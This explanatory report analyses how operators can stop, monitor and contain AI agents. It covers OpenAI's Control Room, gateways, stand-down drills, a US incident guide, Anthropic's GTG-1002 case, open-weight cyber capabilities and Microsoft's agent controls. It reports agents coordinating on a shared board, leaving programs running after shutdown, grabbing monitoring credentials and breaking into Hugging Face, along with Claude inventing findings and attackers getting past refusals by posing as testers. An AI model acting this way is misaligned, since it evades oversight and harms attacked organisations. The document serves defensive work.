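On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system intended to prevent that kind of failure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks and can stop all research work that uses model output, including training and tests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software gets a unique identification number from Control Room. The software sends this number with each request for model output to the inference engine, which runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as ended and the engine refuses its requests.

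OpenAI chose to stop agents at the inference engine because its researchers constantly write and change their jobs, while all of the jobs get model output through a few standard paths. A stop there doesn't depend on the agent obeying or on the job's own software.

According to OpenAI, the job loses access to model output at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

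That figure covers only the time to deliver the stop command. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that it excludes the time to detect a problem and decide what to do, and that the underlying research process may keep running without model output. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures on how many stops came from false alarms.

The July message board suggests how much could happen during each delay. If its 70,000 messages and files arrived over about 126 hours, it received an average of about 560 an hour.

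| Delay | Time | Messages at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait after an order to Control Room | 35 seconds | 5 |
| Limit for showing that an alarm is false | 30 minutes | 280 |
| Manual shutdown in September | About 2.5 hours | 1,400 |
| Alert to first stops on July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes | 3,100 |

Traffic must have exceeded the overall average at times, because the board averaged only about 400 messages an hour in its first three hours. At ten times the average rate, about 54 messages would pass in 35 seconds. The number of messages is also a poor measure of the danger, since a single post can share a whole set of credentials.

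Control Room is a large improvement on a manual shutdown, particularly for a group, because one order can stop every model working under the same job number. However, the July agents came from several test runs and shared one board, so stopping one job could have left the rest of the group active until responders found the other jobs. OpenAI is developing tools that stop work by type of agent or test, which would help if they stopped the whole group without anyone having to identify each member.

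The service also works only if models can't run outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running without Control Room's permission. But in September the agent reached a chatbot outside OpenAI's network, and an OpenAI service can't cut off another company's model.

### Stopping actions at a gateway

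An operator that rents its model usually can't control the inference engine. It can instead route every tool call and network connection through a gateway that refuses them after a stop order. The model can still generate text, but it can't use the tools behind the gateway. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for this kind of control because an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

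A gateway can be more selective than Control Room. For example, it could block internet access while letting an agent finish saving its work. It can also stop agents that run on models from different providers. But it has no effect on actions that take another route, as OpenAI's agents did through the package store. It must also close existing connections, not just refuse new ones.

Like Control Room's figure, any figure for how quickly a gateway refuses a call would leave out the time taken by detection, decision and removal. The table compares these two ways of stopping agents with two others that an operator would probably need.

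| Action | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse model output | The agent's choice of new steps | Programs already running; copied credentials; stored messages |
| Refuse requests at a gateway | New actions through that gateway | Model output; actions by other routes; programs outside the gateway |
| Shut down the sandbox | The agent's software and programs inside the sandbox | Programs and accounts on other systems; copied credentials; stored messages |
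| Revoke credentials | Access that depends on those credentials | Programs that don't need them; new credentials made with a stolen key |

The best order is probably to cut off the agents' model output and outside connections at the same time, since each can take only seconds, then revoke credentials and search for what remains. Responders can copy the evidence in the sandbox before shutting it down, as long as the programs inside have no connection to anything else.

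### The US agencies' guide

The US government published advice on these incidents on October 16. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's term.

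The guide covers "SI control incidents", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The July attack fits this definition, but an attack through planted instructions does not. This distinction is more useful for reports written afterwards than during an alert, when responders may not know whether an outsider is directing the agents and need to stop them either way.

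The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that one practice is for operators to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Without the last condition, agents that disable a monitor would gain time. In July, agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools, although OpenAI doesn't report that they disabled it.

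According to Clubic's French summary of the guide, *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, operators should also cut off the agent automatically and, in serious cases, suspend similar agents. They should then disable any credentials it may have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified copies, and look for hidden ways back in. To fully apply this advice before restarting its tests on July 7, OpenAI would have had to deal with the shared store as well as the weaknesses it found there.

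National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the guide names two channels of particular concern: copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a model without monitoring. An agent that did either could continue after an order to Control Room.

Critics say the guide neglects the organisations that agents attack. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the guide's monitoring advice covers the model, harness, machine and network but not the accounts and credentials through which agents act. The guide does, however, tell operators to disable credentials during their response. The co-founder also says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Such a delay is a serious problem for removal, because a victim that doesn't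 know about a theft has no reason to cancel the stolen credential.

### Testing whether a whole team stops

Homeland Security News Wire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer reach any system or do anything. It argues that agents should have no access to the organisation's systems until they pass, and that the drill must cover agents working as a team.

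A test of one agent can miss problems that only appear in a group. If a stop order works on 99% of agents, a drill with one agent would almost certainly succeed, but an order to 1,200 agents would leave about 12 running. A central system that refuses to give agents model output avoids these separate failures, but if it fails, it may fail for every agent at once.

A realistic drill would reproduce what agents left behind in July. The operator could give a team harmless tasks and test credentials, and have one agent start a background program and another leave a note in a shared folder. After the stop order, observers would record the last action by any agent or program and check whether the credentials still worked. They would then start a new group of agents to see whether it picked up the old work. The drill should include the staff who answer alerts, because the long delay in September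 came after a person had seen the alarm.

Drills can't show how a group would react if it expected the order to stop. The July agents adopted words for pausing one another's plans and left programs running after their own shutdowns. So it would be wise to repeat the drill in a more isolated environment, with agents instructed to resist being stopped.

### The cost of stopping harmless work

A rule that favours stopping will interrupt many agents that have done nothing wrong. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping harmless work, an operator should stop the agents when

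p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, stopping the agents is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by stopping a real attack would be more than 99 times the loss from stopping them needlessly. A break-in at another company could easily meet that condition if a needless stop wastes an hour of a test's computing time. It might not if the agents are halfway through updating a hospital's records, because an abrupt stop could damage them.

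Operators can lower C by pausing agents instead of ending their runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works for long periods. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session if the model seems to be bypassing a restriction. The user then examines the session and can resume it if the alarm was false. This works well for one person's agent, but a user reviewing one of hundreds of agents would need to know what the others had been doing. Credentials may also expire during a pause, so some work will fail even if the operator resumes it promptly.

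Poor records make broad stops more likely. Japan's AI safety institute warns that organisations that can't establish the scope of an incident may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". After the September incident, OpenAI paused much of the tool-based work of its most capable models. The pause may well have been justified, but it affected far more work than the run that caused it. The Insider reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet.

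Control Room can also cause a very broad stop by accident, because inference engines refuse all requests whenever the service is down. The Insider reports that this rule applied to research on frontier models at launch and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule is safer because agents could otherwise escape control by disabling the service, but it means that an ordinary technical fault can halt all of the company's AI research.

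An automatic stop is still worth that risk for dangerous tests. Participants at a NIST workshop in May had already warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For agents in everyday use, an operator could automatically block only the riskiest actions, such as using a new credential on an outside system, and let a person decide whether to stop the rest.

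## What can be done when the attacker runs the agents?

Isolation and internal monitoring work only if the operator wants to stop its agents from cooperating. A human attacker who runs a group of agents wants them to cooperate, and will give them a shared folder so they can exchange passwords. The attacker also decides what the agents can reach, and would receive any alarm about unexpected teamwork. A model's training may still make it refuse, but the attacker writes the instructions and can try different ones.

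The model's provider and the organisations under attack can still intervene, though each sees only part of what the group is doing.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors, using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

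People chose the targets. The attackers' software then had Claude split the work among other Claude agents. The software also kept a record of progress, so an intrusion could resume days later or pass from one human operator to another.

The operators made the most consequential decisions. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their work. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work overall.

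Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers (automatic filters) for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The published evidence is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, explain why it attributes the campaign to China, or provide technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own records. The 80–90% estimate is based on the volume, pattern and speed of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that software issued the requests, but weaker evidence of how much judgement the agents exercised. Anthropic could also see only what the group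 did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Refusing requests and vetting customers

GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The claim was plausible because honest testers and intruders do many of the same things. A provider that refused every request to scan a network would stop some attacks but lose the testers as customers.

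Attackers can also repeat a request. If a model refuses a task 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But each refusal on a provider's own service is also a sign of possible misuse, and the provider can investigate accounts with many refusals.

Some evidence suggests that refusals can withstand simple tricks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude with GLM-5.3, a competing model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, and a state-sponsored group wouldn't limit itself to simple techniques.

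A provider can also vet the customer, which is easier than guessing the purpose of each request. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave the defenders a head start on attackers.

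Vetting would have required GTG-1002's operators to prove that they worked for the firms they claimed to represent. A well-funded group could still set up a front company or steal a real customer's login. A vetted account would be especially worth stealing because it has fewer restrictions, so the provider has to keep monitoring it after approval.

Restricting access also excludes some legitimate users. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. A provider could reduce this problem by making registration quick and cheap, but quick checks are easier to fool.

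### An attack divided among accounts

An attacker who expects bans can open many accounts and give each a small part of the work. A provider can try to link these accounts by looking for shared payment details, network addresses or unusual instructions. The instructions may be the most useful clue, because one attacker's harness is likely to send similar text from every account. None of these clues is conclusive, since colleagues share network addresses and thousands of unrelated customers may use the same popular harness.

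As an illustration, suppose an attack needs 300 suspicious requests in a day, and each provider investigates any account, or set of linked accounts, that sends more than 100.

| How the attacker divides the requests equally | Most that a provider sees in one account | Most that a provider sees after linking every account |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 300 | 300 |
| Ten accounts with one provider | 30 | 300 |
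| Ten accounts, two with each of five providers | 30 | 60 |

Linking accounts exposes an attacker who sends all 300 requests through one provider. If the attacker splits them among five providers, linking doesn't expose the attacker, even though every provider links its own accounts perfectly. The five would have to combine their information to see all 300 requests.

Agents can still cooperate when an attack is divided among providers, because the attacker's software can take what one provider's model discovers and include it in a task for another's. GTG-1002's software already combined results from many Claude sessions, so it might not have needed a complete redesign to add a second provider.

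The provider must also decide when to close the accounts it has linked. Closing the first one immediately may warn the attacker, but waiting to find the rest lets the intrusions continue. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which seems right when an attacker is inside other organisations' systems. A ban doesn't remove access the attacker has already gained, and Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had passed continuing access to other teams after its initial intrusions.

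### What providers tell one another

Anthropic says it notified "industry partners" about GTG-1002 and calls for the industry to share more threat information. It doesn't say whether those partners included rival model providers, or whether it gave them anything that could identify the group's accounts.

Providers also share information by publishing it. A public catalogue of security research lists 37 group labels like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Common labels help analysts discuss the same attackers, but another provider can't work out which accounts to close from a label alone. It would need details such as payment identifiers or text from the attacker's harness, and need them within hours. Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing such details, including their customers' privacy and the risk of helping a competitor.

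The July incident, although no human directed it, shows that the victim and the provider may each hold only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, but the company could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and only the stolen credentials connected the two sets of records. A provider could therefore search its records for credentials that a victim reports stolen, preferably using a coded fingerprint so that the victim doesn't have to reveal the credentials.

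### Models that anyone can download

None of this works against an open-weight model on an attacker's own machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can't monitor or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Training a model to refuse doesn't solve this, because people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. If the attacker rents machines, the hosting company could still cut off access, but it may not know what the attacker is running.

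In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts that attackers will use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of an intrusion. How soon this happens depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

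AISI also tested whether the models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released, so a gap of four to seven months understates how far V4-Pro was behind the frontier on this test.

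The estimate has other limits. AISI didn't tune its setup to get the best from the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their ability slightly. AISI tested the models on only a few simulated networks, none of which had active defenders. It also cautioned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large advance that closed models such as Mythos Preview had made in April.

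Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, did not match it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it did not achieve full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

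In August, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Those figures come from Anthropic's tests, and one benchmark can't show that the two models are equally good at running a whole intrusion. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI.

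The newest estimate is four to six months. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes it to AISI in December, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. He expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027. The estimates since July don't show a clear trend because they cover different models and tests.

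Developers of open-weight models can do the most before release. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave those partners time to find weaknesses. But once the weights were public, Anthropic's researchers could alter the model to refuse less often and still perform most normal tasks.

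### Defences at the target

A well-defended target can stop an attack whichever model the attacker uses, so defences matter most against downloaded models, which no provider can switch off. Attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

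That test, called Zero Energy, is the best indication of what targets may soon face. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted route for an attack. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke in on every completed run. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, one attempt on each of 30 networks, about as many as GTG-1002 targeted, would cost roughly $5,000 in model use.

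The amount of work would vary across real networks. Most are messier than Zero Energy, and AISI's network had no security staff watching for intruders. Haigh says the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thinks the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks on their own.

As a basic precaution, an organisation can take services off the public internet if they don't need to be there, and find and remove credentials that its staff have left in public files. Such a search would have caught the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset in July. Passkeys also help, because a stolen password alone is then not enough to log in. Limiting what each account can do reduces the damage from any credentials that attackers still steal.

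Network segmentation divides an organisation's systems into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that an intruder who controls one machine can't reach all the others. Zero Energy had separate zones for corporate work, management and research, but a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that were meant to block access. This happened even though outside specialists had helped AISI build the network, so ordinary companies should expect similar mistakes and test their barriers regularly.

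Haigh also advises organisations to repair weaknesses within hours, not days. In an experiment, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working attack. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. A company that took three days to install the repair would have been exposed to such an attack for more than two days.

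Organisations may not be able to repair everything within hours when there are so many flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that some people called "Black October", and cites reports that it strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Organisations will probably have to repair systems exposed to the internet first and disconnect those they can't repair in time.

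The target has an advantage over a provider in detecting an attack because it can see every recorded action against its own systems, even if the attacker has divided the work among ten accounts and five providers. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face from many short-lived sandboxes. The company's AI models searched its security records for suspicious signals, and the connections between those signals revealed the intrusion. Software can use the group-detection methods described earlier to look for such connections, such as several unfamiliar machines using the same stolen credential.

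Hugging Face still took about two days to shut the agents out after they first extracted its secrets. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The target also needs a way to isolate compromised systems while keeping essential services running, as Haigh recommends in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Otherwise staff may hesitate to act on an early alarm.

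### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the July attack. This required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and says it completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

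So the safeguards obstructed the victim but not the intruders, whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for testing. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) notes that a Chinese open-weight model helped an American company respond to an attack by an American model. Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It doesn't conclude that providers should remove their safeguards.

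Vetted access could solve part of the problem if security teams registered before they needed it. Providers already allow some defensive work, and Anthropic used Claude extensively to investigate GTG-1002. But a vetted team would still have to send the attacker's files, including any stolen credentials in them, to an outside company. Hugging Face avoided this by running its own copy of GLM-5.2.

Organisations without suitable computers may have to rely on a provider. The provider could offer them an emergency process that verifies their identity through a known security contact and temporarily permits the analysis of attack records. It should still refuse to build new attacks, since an intruder might pose as a victim. This limited permission would be easier to enforce than a general exemption for security work, although investigators sometimes need to reproduce an attack to understand it.

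## Can today's AI infrastructure carry these measures, and at what cost?

Operators can already buy most of the controls for individual agents. They can give an agent its own virtual machine, network limits and account, and try out permissions that last for only one task. Controls that treat several agents as a group are still almost entirely at the research stage.

Ordinary companies depend heavily on Microsoft for the measures they can use, because so many of them run Windows and manage their accounts with Entra, Microsoft's service for controlling who can access which systems. Microsoft released new containers for agents in October 2026 and previewed new permission controls in November.

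### Microsoft's containers and permissions

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) restrict what an agent can do on a computer. They became generally available on October 7, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and the container blocks everything else. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can change the website's files, but it can only read the web server's settings, even if changing them would be the fastest way to finish. It also can't add to its own permissions.

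Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container. The lightest run code quickly, while others provide a separate Windows desktop or a set of Linux tools. The fourth type, a small virtual machine for the riskiest work, is still experimental. According to IlSoftware.it, the virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly but takes more computing resources and effort to manage.

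An agent can get stuck if its developer forgot to list an essential file. MXC therefore has a learning mode, which blocks forbidden actions and records them, and a permissive mode, which records them but lets them through. The permissive mode is useful for testing with harmless data, but with real data it would let the agent do what the rules are supposed to prevent.

Like other sandboxes, MXC doesn't stop two agents from exchanging notes through a folder that both may write to.

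Dynamic Permissions, the feature that appeared in Entra in November, is at an earlier stage. *What's new in Microsoft Security* (Rayani, 2026) lists least privilege among that month's improvements. Microsoft intends an agent to start with little or no authority and to receive permissions only for an approved task and only while it lasts (Bradley, 2026, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*). But when Bradley tried the preview on November 17, it didn't support many types of resource, and some applications reported "Unable to check". He expects hardly any companies to adopt it in its present form.

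The preview also lets a company name pairs of roles that one account must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. This would not stop the leak described earlier, in which one agent reads a confidential file and another sends it out, because neither account holds both permissions. Each rule covers roles on a single resource, but the leak involves two. To catch it, Microsoft would have to let a rule cover every account that can write to the same place.

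### What operators can deploy now

TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* reports that a company can also give each agent a Windows virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres, with its own account and tighter permissions than a person would have. Microsoft says Agent 365, its product for managing agents, is generally available both for agents that borrow a user's access and for those with their own. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* reports that automatic creation and removal of agents' accounts is only in public preview.

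The table compares the seven main measures. An outbound allowlist is a list of the only destinations that a program may contact.

| Measure | Status | Documented deployment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Available now | Claude Cowork; Microsoft's cloud machines for agents | MXC's small virtual machines are experimental |
| Outbound allowlists | Available now | Claude Cowork; MXC | Agents can exchange messages through an approved destination |
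| Separate agent identities | Available for many agents | Entra and Agent 365 | Microsoft has promised, but not yet released, separate identities for agents on Windows computers |
| Task-limited permissions | Partly deployed | Dynamic Permissions, in preview | Many resources lack support, and rules cover one account at a time |
| Message gateways | Partly deployed | Mazuz's system; no documented large deployment | No published test results |
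| Reasoning monitors | Partly deployed | OpenAI's monitoring of training and tests | Newer models may be harder to monitor |
| Group detectors | Research | None found | No published results on a real intrusion |

Some of the gaps may close soon. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity is developing separate AI systems to watch its agents and flag actions that may be unauthorised. One of its researchers warns that the best methods could change within months, so a company would be unwise to build its defences around one monitor.

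### How many organisations keep track of their agents?

Nobody appears to have independently measured what share of organisations list their agents, give them separate identities or monitor them. The surveys that companies quote may measure something else. For example, Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) cites a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for responding to technical incidents. Of the 1,250 professionals surveyed at large companies, 66% had used AI tools against company policy, but this result does not show whether those companies kept an inventory of agents.

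Internet scans are better evidence than managers' answers because they count systems directly. Sabin reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, found nearly 268,000 publicly reachable systems running AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier. Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a program that can connect agents to other services, and about two-thirds of those used versions with a recently disclosed critical vulnerability. Censys also found more than 54,000 exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their personal accounts.

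A scan can't show whether the owner knows about a system, and it misses agents inside private networks. Sabin also cautions that the results don't establish how many of these systems an attacker could exploit. The results do show that the number of systems to keep track of is growing quickly.

Even an independent survey could overstate how well companies monitor agents. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that dashboards and logs are not enough, and that companies should be judged on whether they would catch a misbehaving agent. OpenAI's tools did raise alerts about July's activity, but the company missed the attack on Hugging Face. Korman overstates this failure when he says OpenAI had all the logs and caught none of the activity. A better survey would measure how long staff at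 each company took to find a harmless, unapproved agent started as a test.

### Why the parts are hard to connect

Companies built many of their shared services before they used agents. Replacing a package store may mean changing every program that installs software from it. Older applications also often lack an API, an interface through which other programs can send requests, so Microsoft gives agents Windows machines where they can use the same screens as a person. A gateway can easily distinguish an API request to read an invoice from one to pay it, but this is hard to do from mouse clicks and pictures of a screen. The old application therefore has to enforce the limits on what an agent may do.

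Old access rules can also give agents access that nobody decided they should have. Entra can automatically add accounts to a group when they match a rule, and *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) warns that agents' accounts may match too. An agent could then gain the group's access to files and applications. Microsoft lists related problems, including policies that miss agents because they were written for people, and agents' accounts that no longer have an owner.

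Separate systems may also count agents differently. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity, with extra permissions only when a task needs them. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* treats each run of a task as a separate agent, even if the same software runs again the next day. A company that used both could have one agent in one log and 300 in another for the same work. To match the entries, every system would need to record the same run number.

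Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that Microsoft's new security platform can collect data through more than 500 connectors. These make it easier to bring logs together, but can't supply a run number that nobody recorded or correct inaccurate times. METR had to reconstruct when agents posted messages in July, and warns of small errors. If the clocks on two systems can each be wrong by 30 seconds, an investigator can't be sure of the order of events less than a minute apart, and so might not be able to tell whether an agent read a stolen password before using it.

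An agent's software and permissions may also change during a task. It can write a new program, install a package or receive a credential after the operator's last review. Entra now compares the permissions accounts should have with the ones they have, but only once a day, according to Gerke. In July, agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters in under 13 hours, less than the time between daily checks.

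*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes choosing an agent's credentials separately for each task. The agent's role would limit which credentials it could receive, a classifier would estimate which ones the task requires, and fixed rules would forbid dangerous combinations. This would be safer than giving an agent every credential its role might ever need, which Noyan describes as the usual practice. However, the classifier could misunderstand the task, and an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another credential would have to request it.

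When several organisations own the systems, they also have to agree on how to implement these measures. If ten companies negotiated log formats in pairs, they would need 45 agreements. A common standard would be simpler, but a company that adopted it late could leave a gap in the logs.

### What it costs to monitor agents

A simple formula estimates how much monitoring adds to the cost of running the agents' models:

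added cost = share of activity reviewed × amount read per unit produced × monitor price relative to agent price.

If a monitor reads everything once and costs a fifth as much as the agent's model for the same amount of text, the formula gives 1 × 1 × 0.2, or 20%. Staff time is extra. The result changes greatly with the way the monitor works:

| Arrangement | Share reviewed | Amount read | Relative price | Added cost |
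|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything once with a cheaper model | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Read a random tenth of runs | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Read everything once with a model as expensive as the agent's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Read the whole record so far after each tenth of the task | 1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 110% |

The last arrangement costs so much because the monitor reads the beginning ten times. This arrangement may be needed to catch an attack whose steps look harmless on their own. The operator could save money by giving the monitor a summary of earlier steps, but the summary might omit a clue that would reveal the attack.

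Random sampling is better at detecting groups of agents than lone agents. A monitor that reads one run in ten has a 10% chance of reading a particular agent's run, but an 88% chance of reading at least one run from a group of 20. This helps only if that run contains evidence of the group.

METR's investigation of the July attack used API credits worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, though it was a different kind of work.

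METR's spending covered an investigation, which takes more work than routine monitoring. A routine monitor mainly has to decide whether someone should take a closer look, while METR's AI analysts had to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did and why, going back to the same long records with new questions. The credits also paid for experiments, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts before the third visit. METR didn't publish what the agents under investigation cost to run, so its spending can't be converted into a percentage like those in the table. The figure is more useful for showing how expensive an attack can be to investigate afterwards, though it excludes the investigators' time.

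### A laboratory, a cloud customer and a small firm

A frontier laboratory, which develops the most advanced models, has the most control over its agents. It can read their full reasoning, train probes on their activations and stop their jobs at the inference engine. But it may run tens of thousands of agents at once, sometimes with safety filters off, and its researchers constantly change the software. It can probably absorb a 20% increase in model costs more easily than it can do the engineering work, although computing power used for monitors is not available for research.

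A cloud customer rents its models and machines, so it can usually buy isolation and separate identities instead of building them. The price may depend on the customer's licence. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents Microsoft's new agent controls as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large companies. The customer can't read the models' activations and may not see their full reasoning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

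The customer should therefore focus on what agents do and what they send one another. It can also prepare to restrict many agents at once. Microsoft describes labelling agents' identities, for example by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and blocking every agent with a particular label. This could quickly cut off a suspicious group if staff had already labelled its members.

A small firm with five agents and no security team can track its agents in a spreadsheet. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists which controls need the E7 subscription and which a small nonprofit can use now. If Pravda.ru's *Microsoft lança Project Perception para monitorizar agentes de IA* is right, every commercial subscription includes a basic inventory of agents, and Microsoft plans more advanced controls for smaller businesses.

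Staff time is a bigger problem for the small firm than the cost of models. If it spends $500 a month on agents, monitoring at 20% adds only $100. But keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week would take more than four full-time employees. The firm would do better to run long tasks during working hours, stop agents automatically when an alarm goes unanswered, and avoid giving unrelated agents a shared folder. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber also recommends in ITPro requiring human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deletions.

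### Weighing the cost against an incident

Checks slow agents down even when nothing is wrong. If an agent makes 500 tool calls during a task, an automatic check that takes two seconds per call adds about 17 minutes. If a person must also approve ten of those calls and spends five minutes on each, that adds another 50 minutes, and the task has to wait overnight if the person has gone home.

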